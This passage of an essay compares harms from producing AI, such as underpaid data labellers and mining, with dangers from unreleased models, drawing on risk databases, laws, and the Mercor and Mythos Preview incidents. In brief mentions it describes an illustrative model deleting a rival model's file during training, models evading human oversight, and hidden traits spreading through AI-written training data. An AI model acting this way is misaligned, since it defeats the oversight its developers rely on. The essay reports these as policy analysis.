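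A regulator who most wanted to avoid the worst outcome would prevent the gamble, while one who most wanted to prevent any deaths would stop the production process. Comparing expected losses gives no reason to prefer either choice. It also means counting the millionth death as no worse than the first, although a million deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and destroy communities.

The last row of the table depends on everyone sharing the risk equally, which seldom happens in production. If all 100 deaths fall on one group of miners, each miner faces a far higher risk than the people who will use the model, but the expected loss is still 100. That figure doesn't show whether the miners were told of the danger or who profits from their deaths. A company's managers might be among the million people at risk from the model, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful, but they are unlikely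 to work in the mine.

The 100 expected deaths from a disaster are also less certain than the 100 from mining. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be 1,000 deaths, and if it were 1 in 100,000, it would be ten. Nobody has the data to tell these odds apart for a new kind of model, whereas investigators can count deaths at a mine. Uncertainty is a poor reason to treat the risk as zero, but it makes the two figures much less likely to be equal than the arithmetic suggests.

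## How risk catalogues, research papers and laws sort the two

A regulator can compare a dangerous AI model with a deadly mine only if both are on its list of concerns. Many such lists exist, and they often use different words for the same risk. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) combines 74 of them into one database of 1,725 risks.

### Where two catalogues put each harm

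Slattery and colleagues coded most of the risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they are an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether they occur before or after deployment. Each of these three codes has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. A separate set of 24 headings describes the kind of harm.

The table applies the codes to five cases. These are illustrations rather than entries from the database.

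| Case | Cause | Intent | Timing | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies an unreleased model's weights | Human | Intentional | Before deployment | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| A contractor underpays people who label training data | Human | Intentional | Before deployment | Inequality and declining job quality |
| Violent images traumatise a labeller | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment | Inequality and declining job quality |
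| Mining metal for servers pollutes a river | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment | Environmental harm |
| A model deletes a rival model's file during training | AI | Intentional | Before deployment | AI pursuing its own goals |

All five have the same timing code, so a search of the database for "pre-deployment" risks would mix the concerns of both fields. The theft and the underpayment also match on cause and intent, since people do both deliberately, so only the heading separates them. The cause code is more useful for separating theft from a model's own misbehaviour, two risks that safety researchers tend to discuss together.

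The headings fit some cases better than others. The one for environmental harm explicitly includes the materials and carbon footprint of AI hardware. The one for job quality describes inequality from the widespread *use* of AI, such as automation, so harm to the people who help make AI doesn't fit it well. The one for centralised power and unfairly distributed benefits could cover concerns from both fields, such as a company using a secret model to gain political power, or an industry whose profits don't reach the places that supply its labour and minerals.

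Of the coded entries, 13% concern risks before deployment and 62% concern risks after it. The other 25% span both periods or have no clear timing. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems may lead people to overlook threats from development itself.

The 13% figure measures how often risk frameworks list such risks, not how likely or severe they are. It also depends on what counts as deployment. The short definition leaves open whether a company has "deployed" a model that only its employees use. If it has, an employee's misuse of that model would be a post-deployment risk. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their timing codes simplify a process in which developers keep retraining released models. They have not tested whether outsiders would assign the same codes.

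*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalogue that IBM created for organisations deciding how to use and govern AI. The catalogue sorts risks by whether they come from a model's inputs, from inference (running the model), from its outputs, or from something non-technical. The non-technical group includes "human exploitation", which concerns poor pay and conditions for the people who help train models.

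Badly prepared training data would presumably be an input risk, so the atlas separates the quality of the labels from the treatment of the people who made them, although rushed, badly paid work could affect both. The division is reasonable for a company that buys a finished model, since its engineers can test for the effects of bad data but cannot raise a labeller's wages. However, it may also encourage the company to see exploitation as another department's responsibility.

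### How much the two fields write about production

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* reviews 3,550 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and can be used to estimate how much attention each notion gets in research. The ethics half consists of all 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since they began in 2018. No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so the safety half combines 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 from safety organisations and individual researchers. It includes papers without peer review but excludes blog posts.

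They drew up 60 categories of risk for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from both lists. The second round shows which papers from one field deal with risks that the other field studies.

Some risks appear almost only in ethics papers, including software that manages and monitors workers, unequal effects of climate change, and the collection of data without consent. Others appear almost only in safety papers, such as models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer, and secret collusion between systems.

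The researchers found seven areas of overlap:

- models that are hard to interpret
- badly specified systems
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- a lack of openness about data
- data that changes after training
- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers often approach these harms differently. For example, ethics researchers want to know where data came from so that someone can be accountable for it, while safety researchers want to know how the data affects what a model can do.

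Even the ethics papers rarely cover harm to workers and the environment. Bias in automated decisions comes up 843 times in the counts. Abuse of crowd workers and other data workers comes up 16 times, energy use and carbon emissions 14, climate inequity 12, unsustainable data centres seven, and mining and electronic waste from hardware two. Together, these five topics account for at most 51 papers, or about 3% of the ethics half.

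Two things make the topic look smaller than it is. The researchers counted 59 papers whose proposals for dealing with risks concerned labour and crowdwork conditions, so some papers evidently study data work even though its abuse is not one of their main categories of risk. The ethics half also excludes journals and conferences in other disciplines, which publish much of the work on mines and labour. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues used a different search and found that extraction was a prominent topic in research on general-purpose models.

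The safety list has no category for stolen weights or internal use. Its nearest categories are self-improving systems, with 37 papers, and "instrumental goals", with 120. Instrumental goals are aims, such as acquiring resources, that a system might adopt because they help with almost any other aim. The review excluded blog posts, so it left out METR's argument, which appeared as one. But among the papers it counted, neither danger before release nor extraction is a mainstream topic, even in the field more concerned with that topic.

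The review recommends "critical bridging", or cooperation that starts from shared problems. The three alternatives it describes are attacking the other field, ignoring it, and sharing conferences while talking past each other. It argues that researchers who work separately on the same problem tend to reinvent each other's ideas, and that policymakers get a fuller picture when the fields compare results. It does not assume that the two communities will agree on values first, and it accepts that some disagreements will remain.

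This is a good case for joint work on benchmarks or interpretability. The case is weaker for production, which is not one of the seven areas of overlap, although better governance could help with both kinds of harm. The review also found that the wording of safety papers is becoming more like that of ethics papers. The fields may be converging, but the researchers point out that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more alike.

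### How seldom the two fields collaborate

Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within one field. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model classified as relevant.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how closely co-authorship connects safety and ethics researchers. Of the pairs with one researcher from each field, 16.9% were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-author steps. Shuffling the field labels at random, while leaving the co-author network unchanged, raised the figure to 21.5%. The fields are therefore further apart than chance would explain, but the gap is modest.

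They also found that 88.1% of the paths connecting the two fields run through the top 5% of authors. The abstract states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, but the detailed results describe authors rather than papers. When the labels were shuffled, the share was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network however it is divided, so their importance reveals little about the split between safety and ethics.

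Neither study shows whether researchers interested in production are more or less divided than their colleagues. So few papers cover the subject that a handful of joint projects could change the answer.

### Which laws apply

Five recent laws are the most relevant to the two notions. Their status differs a good deal.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk from advanced models |
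| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Catastrophic risk from advanced models |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | AI systems and models, including their energy use |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 | People who work through online platforms |
| EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive | Narrowed in early 2026, applies to companies from July 2029 | Human rights and environmental harm in value chains |

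### Internal use under American law

SB 53 comes close to METR's view of where danger lies. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the law can apply to a model that is only stored on a server. But the risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false tip in a police spam folder falls far below that threshold.

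According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, SB 53 and the RAISE Act have nearly identical provisions on internal use. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight, and send the state confidential summaries of these assessments every quarter. The main public reports on a model are due only when the company releases it.

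The state laws differ in how officials learn about problems. New York requires developers to register and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California has no register and allows 15 days, but it protects whistleblowers. Both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They would give some protection to a safety tester at an AI company who reports a dangerous model, but not to someone who labels data for a contractor in Nairobi and wants to complain about unpaid wages.

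*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three weaknesses in these laws. The most basic is their unclear scope. Developers have to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, which could mean how many employees use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on its work.

Internal models also change faster than the reporting schedule. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it and give it new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do far more, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The next quarterly summary would have to cover the model, but the regulator would not see the underlying test results.

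The third weakness is that regulators depend on companies for information. Customers and independent researchers can examine a public model, but they usually don't know that an internal one exists. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, which has not become law, would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would not affect a company that kept the model to itself.

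The break-in at Hugging Face also suggests that even a 72-hour deadline is of little use when a company does not know it has anything to report. OpenAI took more than a week to find out that its models were involved. Monitoring has to improve before faster reporting can help much.

### Internal use under the EU AI Act

It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (current version May 2026) leaves the question open but finds good arguments that it does.

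The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use" in the EU. Its rules for general-purpose models are narrower and apply only to models on the market. But according to a recital, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, a model counts as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. A company that wants a model to do research will usually give it tools and access to code, which makes it part of a system.

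The Act exempts systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. According to the analysis, this exemption is narrow because the Act treats research aimed at a product differently. The exemption would probably cover a model trained to study deception in the laboratory, but not one that helps to build the next commercial model.

The boundary is still vague, so the analysis draws on EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. That limit has no obvious equivalent for AI research. The analysis also cites the Large Hadron Collider as an example of scientific research on an enormous scale, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on size.

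Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a system enters service. If a company later puts a model on the market, its duty to assess and reduce the most serious risks also covers the model's development. A model that the company only ever tests may not be covered at all. The research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in could be an example, even if OpenAI had tested it in Europe.

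*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concludes more confidently that the Act would cover most internal models in regular use. But it relies on an earlier version of the same legal analysis, so the agreement between the two is not independent support. It also predicts that European regulators will receive only a general description of a company's safety procedures for such models, because detailed reports are due when a model goes on the market. This seems inconsistent, because if building a model into an internal system counts as putting it on the market, the detailed report should presumably be due then too.

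### Energy, labour and value chains

The AI Act deals directly with one effect of building AI, its energy use. Developers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, and they can base the estimate on the computing they used. They must give this documentation to the authorities on request but do not have to publish it. Developers of freely available open models are exempt unless the model poses the large-scale dangers that the Act calls systemic risk.

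The documentation does not have to cover water, minerals or labour. Another EU law requires annual reports of energy and water use, but only from larger data centres in the EU. Extraction differs from consumption in who bears the burden of supplying the resources and who benefits, and neither figure would show that.

Labour law deals with pay and conditions more directly, but it mostly doesn't cover work done abroad. The American federal minimum wage does not apply to work done in a foreign country. The EU's Platform Work Directive presumes that people are employees when a platform directs and controls their work. It applies wherever the platform is based, but only to work done in the EU. It could help some of the people in France who do small data tasks at home, but not the workers in Madagascar who serve French clients. Those workers already had contracts, so a presumption of employment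 might not have helped them much even if it had applied.

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is better suited to a value chain that crosses borders. It requires companies to look for, and prevent or reduce, actual and potential harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and among their suppliers. Suppliers include companies that provide raw materials or help develop a product or service, so both mining and data labelling could count.

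This law comes closest to Tubaro's view that AI producers should answer for the people and resources they use. But it covers far fewer companies than the EU first planned. After the changes of early 2026, it applies to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. The largest American technology companies easily exceed that figure, but many AI start-ups do not. Companies do not have to comply until July 2029, and many of today's data workers will have left their jobs by then.

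A narrower EU regulation already requires importers to check whether tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold come from mines that finance armed conflict. AI hardware contains tantalum, but the regulation covers imports of ores and metals rather than finished servers. It does not cover cobalt or nickel, which are mined at Ambatovy.

### Whether one law covers both

None of these laws fully covers both senses of harm. The AI Act's text comes closest. It requires developers of the most capable models to protect them against theft and reduce systemic risk, and it also requires documentation of energy use. But a developer could meet these requirements while a contractor withheld its labellers' wages.

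The due diligence directive has the opposite gap. It covers workers and the environment but has no rules about securing weights or testing models for dangerous capabilities, so it would be poorly suited to regulating dangerous internal models. Because it covers potential harm, a lawyer might still argue that such a model threatens the right to life and so falls within a company's duties, but no court has tested that argument.

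California can expect regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's internal use of its models. If Mythos Preview is on the European market, officials there can ask how much energy it consumed. But none of the five laws yet requires Anthropic to disclose what its crowd workers earned or which countries they worked in.

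## Cases in which one activity produces both

Rules on model security and rules on working conditions seldom refer to each other, although some companies have to deal with both. Mercor, a start-up in San Francisco, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers. It therefore held both personal records of these workers and confidential details of their projects when hackers broke into its systems in March 2026.

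### The breach at Mercor

The hackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had planted code in it that collected passwords and other credentials. As Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026), Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that outside specialists were investigating. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks cyberattacks, Mercor was the first organisation to publicly admit being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign.

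Most of the other details come from people with an interest in the case.

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| The attack on LiteLLM affected Mercor | Mercor |
| Hackers took about four terabytes of data | Lapsus$, an extortion gang, and later the plaintiffs |
| The data includes recorded interviews and identity documents | Lapsus$ and the plaintiffs |
| The data includes screenshots of contractors' computers | The plaintiffs |
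| The data could reveal how AI companies train their models | Press reports |

A Mercor spokesperson declined to say whether anyone had taken contractors' or customers' data, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the four terabytes as Mercor's own finding, but attributes the breakdown to the hackers and court filings. Lapsus$ was auctioning the data, so it had a reason to exaggerate, but it also published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI system. At least some contractors' data therefore probably left the company.

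The plaintiffs in the first California suits were contractors who had trained AI models through Mercor, according to the trade publication HR Dive. One had sent Mercor a tax form containing personal details with each new assignment for a year. Another claims to have already lost significant time dealing with the breach. If the claims are true, the lost time and privacy count as harm on Feinberg's account, because they set back a person's interests. The contractors also face a risk of identity theft, which may never lead to injury. American judges do not always accept lesser problems as injuries. Law360's *Healthcare Analytics Co. Beats Data Breach Suit, For Good* describes a different case, in which a judge in Michigan dismissed a claim from patients who had received more spam calls after a breach.

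Mercor's surveillance of its contractors may have made their losses in the breach worse by giving the hackers more to steal. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a website about regulatory compliance, summarises a Texas suit alleging that Mercor made contractors run software that took screenshots at random, capturing emails, bank details, medical information and other companies' secrets. A California suit had already challenged monitoring software on workers' own computers in October 2025, five months before the breach.

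### Training secrets and lawsuits

The Next Web, drawing on an article in Wired, reported that the breach may also have revealed how several AI companies choose training data, instruct labellers and plan their training. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic made no public comment at the time.

METR counts the theft of algorithmic secrets as a danger because a thief could use them to build a similar model. By that standard, labelling instructions are a fairly minor secret. They might save a competitor months of trial and error, but it would still need chips, engineers and people to write the data. Any loss was probably mostly commercial. It would become a public danger if it helped someone build a powerful model with weaker safeguards, and nobody has reported that.

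Know-how can also spread without hackers. Mercor works for both AI laboratories and other businesses, and its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". In November 2026 The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor also wants Chinese AI developers as clients. Mercor presumably has to keep each client's secrets from the others, but a supplier that serves several rivals is an attractive target because one break-in could expose them all.

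Mercor stored AI companies' secrets and information about contractors, and one attack may have reached both. The danger to the secrets and the harm to contractors therefore had a common cause, but neither caused the other. Higher pay would not have kept the hackers out, though collecting less information about contractors would have left less to steal. The plaintiffs blame Mercor for lacking basic protections such as encryption and a second login step. The Texas plaintiffs also blame the company that certified LiteLLM's security, which they accuse of fabricating at least 494 compliance reports.

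Mercor faced at least seven class actions by 22 April, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026). One proposed class has more than 40,000 members, but ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026) noted that month that nobody had disclosed how many people the data breach affected. The suits over the breach appear to be unresolved.

In May a new suit accused Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers as independent contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June Mercor asked the judge to send that case to arbitration, a private alternative to court (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). ClaimsHero's *Mercor data breach claim*, a law firm's appeal for clients, also invites contractors to bring individual arbitration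 claims over the breach under their agreement with Mercor. If most claims go to arbitration, the public may learn little about what happened.

The breach does not seem to have deterred investors. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value before the attack. Typical settlements of American data-breach suits between 2018 and 2021 paid $1 to $5 per person, according to a survey cited by ComplianceHub.Wiki. At that rate, a settlement for 40,000 people would total $40,000 to $200,000. The sensitivity of the data could lead to a larger settlement, and a valuation mostly reflects hopes for future business. But so far contractors seem to have suffered more from the breach than Mercor's owners.

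### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group on a private online forum started using the model without permission. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have been involved. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside vendor's systems and had no evidence that the access extended beyond them.

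The connection with Mercor is less certain. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that the group used information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor. The Next Web's account of the Bloomberg story does not mention Mercor. If the connection is real, the breach that exposed contractors' personal data also helped outsiders gain access to a powerful model. But the information that helped them was about Anthropic, and the hackers could have stolen it even from a company that treated its workers well.

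Nobody has identified anyone harmed by the access. The group reportedly used the model out of curiosity, not for cyberattacks. The people at risk were those who relied on software with flaws that Mythos Preview could find. They could not have known about the danger until Bloomberg's report. If it caused no harm in those two weeks, it was close to what Rowe calls pure risk.

This is a borderline case of danger before release. There was no report that anyone stole the weights. Anthropic could in principle cut off the group's access, whereas it could not recall a stolen copy. It had also already released the model, in a limited sense, to eleven named partners and about 40 other organisations.

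Another explanation for the leak is the number of people who had access through those partners. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that there were probably thousands, and that a leak was bound to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 people had access and each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it with an outsider. The chance of at least one leak would be about 95%, even though almost everyone was trustworthy. Reports on the incident do not describe the contractor's pay or conditions, so there is no evidence that extraction contributed to the leak.

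### Labelling abuse for ChatGPT's filter

Work that makes AI safer can also injure the people who do it. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama to have workers in Kenya label text about sexual abuse, violence and hate. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to catch such material before it reached ChatGPT's users.

The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of the $12.50 hourly rate in OpenAI's contracts. Sama replied that the rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Workers described labelling 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. All four of the workers TIME interviewed said that the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions after reading a particularly disturbing passage. Four interviews are too few to show how common such injuries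 were among the few dozen people on the project.

Sama stopped working for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned. When this harmful work ended, some of the labellers moved to lower-paid tasks and others lost their jobs. Sama announced in January 2023 that it would give up all work involving sensitive content, and that July a group of Kenyan workers asked the country's parliament to investigate. In October 2025, an officer of the Data Labelers Association was still describing distressing work without psychological support.

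Unlike the Mercor breach, which created danger, this labelling reduced the risk to ChatGPT's users, though it harmed the labellers. Some of that harm was unavoidable, since somebody had to read abusive text to label it. But the filter did not require low wages or poor support. The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, so about another $200,000 would have doubled the budget for pay, shorter shifts and counselling.

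### People who test models for harmful output

Developers also employ "red teamers", who try to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the problem. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that this work strains people in a different way from content moderation. Moderators look at what others have made, while testers may have to play an abuser or an extremist and keep inventing requests until the model produces harmful output. The paper compares testers with actors, therapists and conflict photographers, and suggests adapting the ways those professionals protect themselves, such as the routines some actors use to step out of a role. The comparison is plausible, but it is not evidence of how many testers become ill.

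Some American contractors who worked through Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, have made a similar complaint in court. They alleged that they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a blog post by the law firm King & Siegel. Scale disputed the claims. The $12.5 million settlement resolves a separate California case about wages and hours, so it is not evidence that the prompts injured anyone.

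The labellers and testers do work that safety researchers want done. A developer that tested its models less would spare some testers distress, but would know less about what its models might do. It would be better to make the work less harmful or to automate it.

### Replacing workers with AI-written labels

Models can now do much of this work. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described an early method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model compared pairs of answers against a written list of principles, and its choices replaced human judgements about which answer was less harmful. People still judged which answers were more helpful.

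Using a model to label abusive text reduces the total amount that people have to read, but not always the amount each worker reads. Suppose a model labels 9,500 of 10,000 abusive passages and passes the 500 hardest to people. Human exposure falls by 95%, but the few remaining workers may spend their whole day on the worst material. The others lose their income, which is serious where jobs are scarce.

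Automation can also make development more dangerous. A model that tests other models has to write harmful requests, so the developer may need to keep a version without the usual refusals. That version would be useful to a thief or a malicious employee.

AI-written data can also carry faults from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. However, the effect depended on both models starting from the same base model, and the researchers did not test safety labels. The experiment gives developers reason to doubt that they can find every fault by reading what a labelling model writes. It does not show that AI-written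 labels are less safe than human ones, and tired people who have to label a passage every two or three minutes also make mistakes.

Replacing data labellers with AI almost certainly reduces the psychological harm to workers, but its effect on safety is harder to judge. A developer could limit the danger by using a labelling model with a different origin from the model being trained, and by paying people well to check a sample of its labels. Those people would still be exposed to some disturbing material, but much less than Sama's workers were.

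### Whether poor conditions make AI companies less secure

One might infer from such cases that AI companies would be more secure if they treated contractors better. An underpaid worker might accept a bribe, an angry one might leak documents, and someone on a three-week contract has little reason to care about the client's secrets. If this is right, higher pay would reduce both extraction and the risk of theft.

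Outsourced workers have been involved in leaks. *Baton v. Ledger SAS* concerns a breach of customers' data at Ledger, a cryptocurrency company, and the court's opinion attributes the breach to two "rogue" employees of an outsourcing firm who conspired with an outsider. But the fact that outsourced workers leaked data is not evidence that low pay or bad treatment made them do it.

People in much better jobs face similar accusations. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale manager, alleging that the manager had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents while in contact with Mercor (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft*). Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* describes a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors argued that the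 engineer had "considerable resources". These are only allegations, but neither of the accused seems to have been a desperate contractor.

The Mercor breach does not support the inference either. The attack on LiteLLM affected thousands of companies, presumably both good and bad employers, and nobody has suggested that a mistreated contractor let the hackers in.

Outsourcing is a more likely link between labour conditions and security. Tubaro and colleagues argue that it cuts workers off from the profits, and it also moves confidential information onto other companies' computers. Poor conditions and weak security could therefore occur together without one causing the other. If so, raising wages would not make a supplier much more secure unless the supplier also limited what each person could see.

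To find out, researchers would have to compare suppliers that do similar work and hold similar secrets but treat their workers differently. There may be too few suppliers for this, since Fairwork's ratings included only eight low scorers and five high ones. Suppose each low scorer had a 10% chance of a leak in a given year and each high scorer had a 5% chance. The two groups together would average about one leak a year, and about one year in three would have none. Confirming even this twofold difference could take decades. Suppliers also have reasons to keep leaks quiet, and the worst-run ones may not notice them.

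Studies of motive might be quicker. Researchers could interview people who have leaked data and ask whether pay, resentment, ideology or something else mattered most, though some would have an incentive to blame their employer. Suppliers could also offer better pay or longer contracts at some sites and see whether staff there reported suspicious approaches from outsiders more often.

Without such evidence, a company that sees badly paid contractors as a security risk might monitor them more closely or stop using them, since either would often be cheaper than paying them more. Mercor's contractors were already complaining about monitoring in 2025, and the plaintiffs allege that the hackers obtained screenshots from that monitoring.

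## Arguments for and against common ground

Dangerous models and badly paid labelling could have other things in common even if better pay would not make AI companies more secure. Safety and ethics researchers both complain that people bear harms and risks they never agreed to, that oversight starts too late, and that companies hide what they do. Each complaint suggests an argument that the two fields are describing the same problem.

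### Consent

The argument from consent starts from the premise that nobody should impose serious burdens on people who have not agreed to bear them. A company that trains a dangerous model puts the public at risk without asking, and one that buys cheap data labels and minerals places burdens on workers and people who live near mines. If none of these people agreed, they all have the same complaint.

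Both fields use the language of consent. METR objects to companies putting the public at risk without its consent. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who used to work on AI ethics at Google, wrote about a lack of consent and exploitative labour practices in the making of language models, as AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022) reported.

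But data workers signed contracts, so they did agree to the work. And AI developers share the danger they create, at least in the worst case. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) describes extinction as a risk that strikes all humans equally. By contrast, a client that commissions the labelling of abusive text never has to read it.

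The reply about contracts only partly succeeds. A contract does not excuse deception or unpaid wages, and people living downstream of a mine did not sign one. But a graduate who knew the wage and took the job consented to it, and the remaining complaint is that it was unfair. Low pay was the most common problem in the survey of Kenyan workers, so the argument from consent leaves out a large part of extractive harm.

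The reply about shared danger is stronger. AI developers may die along with everyone else, but only the developers chose to take the risk. They also expect salaries and shares in return, while most of the people they endanger get nothing comparable. The danger is equal only if everyone dies, and a cyberattack on hospitals, for example, would hurt patients far more than developers.

Even where consent is missing in both cases, it would take different forms. An individual labeller can accept or refuse a job, and an employer can inform that choice by describing the work honestly. No developer can ask eight billion people for permission, and a rule requiring everyone's agreement would let one person block almost any new technology. Consent to a public risk realistically means a decision by a legislature or another public body. METR asks for less than that, arguing that the public has a right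 to understand what is going on so that people can give input or prepare.

### Rules that start at release

Rules that apply only from release cannot prevent earlier harms, such as a labeller's trauma or the theft of a model. Both fields therefore seem to have a reason to want earlier oversight.

However, many rules already apply during production. Minimum wage laws and pollution permits cover a factory from its first day, before it launches any product. METR was criticising a problem specific to AI safety policy, and American states have begun to correct it. California's law covers the development and storage of models. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

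Defenders of the argument can answer that outsourcing weakens labour and environmental law. A Californian company that buys data labels from a firm in Nairobi has to follow California's labour law for its own staff, but the labellers work for the Nairobi firm under Kenyan law.

This is true, but it changes the argument. The gap in labour law concerns where people work and how companies are structured, whereas the gap METR found concerns when rules apply. A Californian labour law that applied from the first day of data collection would still not protect the workers in Nairobi unless it also covered foreign suppliers. Making buyers responsible for foreign suppliers' wages would not cause dangerous models to be tested any earlier.

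A more modest argument for common ground still holds. A government could require developers to file a plan before a large training run, explaining how they will protect the weights and who will label the data on what terms. Officials could then check both at once. This would be convenient, but it would not show that the two problems have much else in common.

### Secrecy

The argument from secrecy fits the evidence better. Outsiders can contest or correct a harm only if they know about it, and AI companies reveal little about their internal models or their data suppliers. For 81 days, the Philadelphia police did not know that a model had sent them a false tip. Customers of French shops did not know that people in Madagascar were watching the cameras.

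Some secrecy, however, protects the public. METR accepts that openness can conflict with security. It compares dangerous capabilities to newly discovered software flaws, which responsible researchers do not announce immediately. It wants companies to publish their safety policies, but not everything about their models.

The information that needs protection is fairly narrow and includes the weights, the ways into the company's systems, and the details of attacks nobody can yet stop. Knowing what labellers earn would not help a thief. Suppliers' names are a harder case, because a list of labelling firms would help unions and journalists but would also show hackers which smaller companies hold a developer's secrets, as Mercor did. One compromise would be to publish wages, countries and numbers of workers, give the suppliers' names to a regulator, and tell workers whose model they are working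 on so that they can complain to the client.

Existing and proposed disclosures mostly serve one of the two fields. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late changes to the state's bill removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public reports, so the state receives confidential summaries instead. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California is carrying out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that the state's choices will affect AI policy elsewhere, so other governments may copy its omissions too.

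DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October 2026 requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. These disclosures would help officials notice if AI systems were starting to conduct AI research on their own. They might also show how much labelling work has shifted from people to models, but they would not show what the remaining labellers earn.

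The disclosure most likely to serve both fields is probably a record of every outside firm that works on a model, including what its staff can see, where they work and on what terms. Security teams need to know who has access in order to protect it, and labour inspectors need to know where people work in order to visit. Officials would have to guard the record because it could also help someone steal the model.

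### Who can report a problem

Insiders often know about a problem long before any official report, but confidentiality agreements can keep them quiet. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained publicly that such agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Many data workers sign confidentiality agreements too, but few have that kind of wealth or press support.

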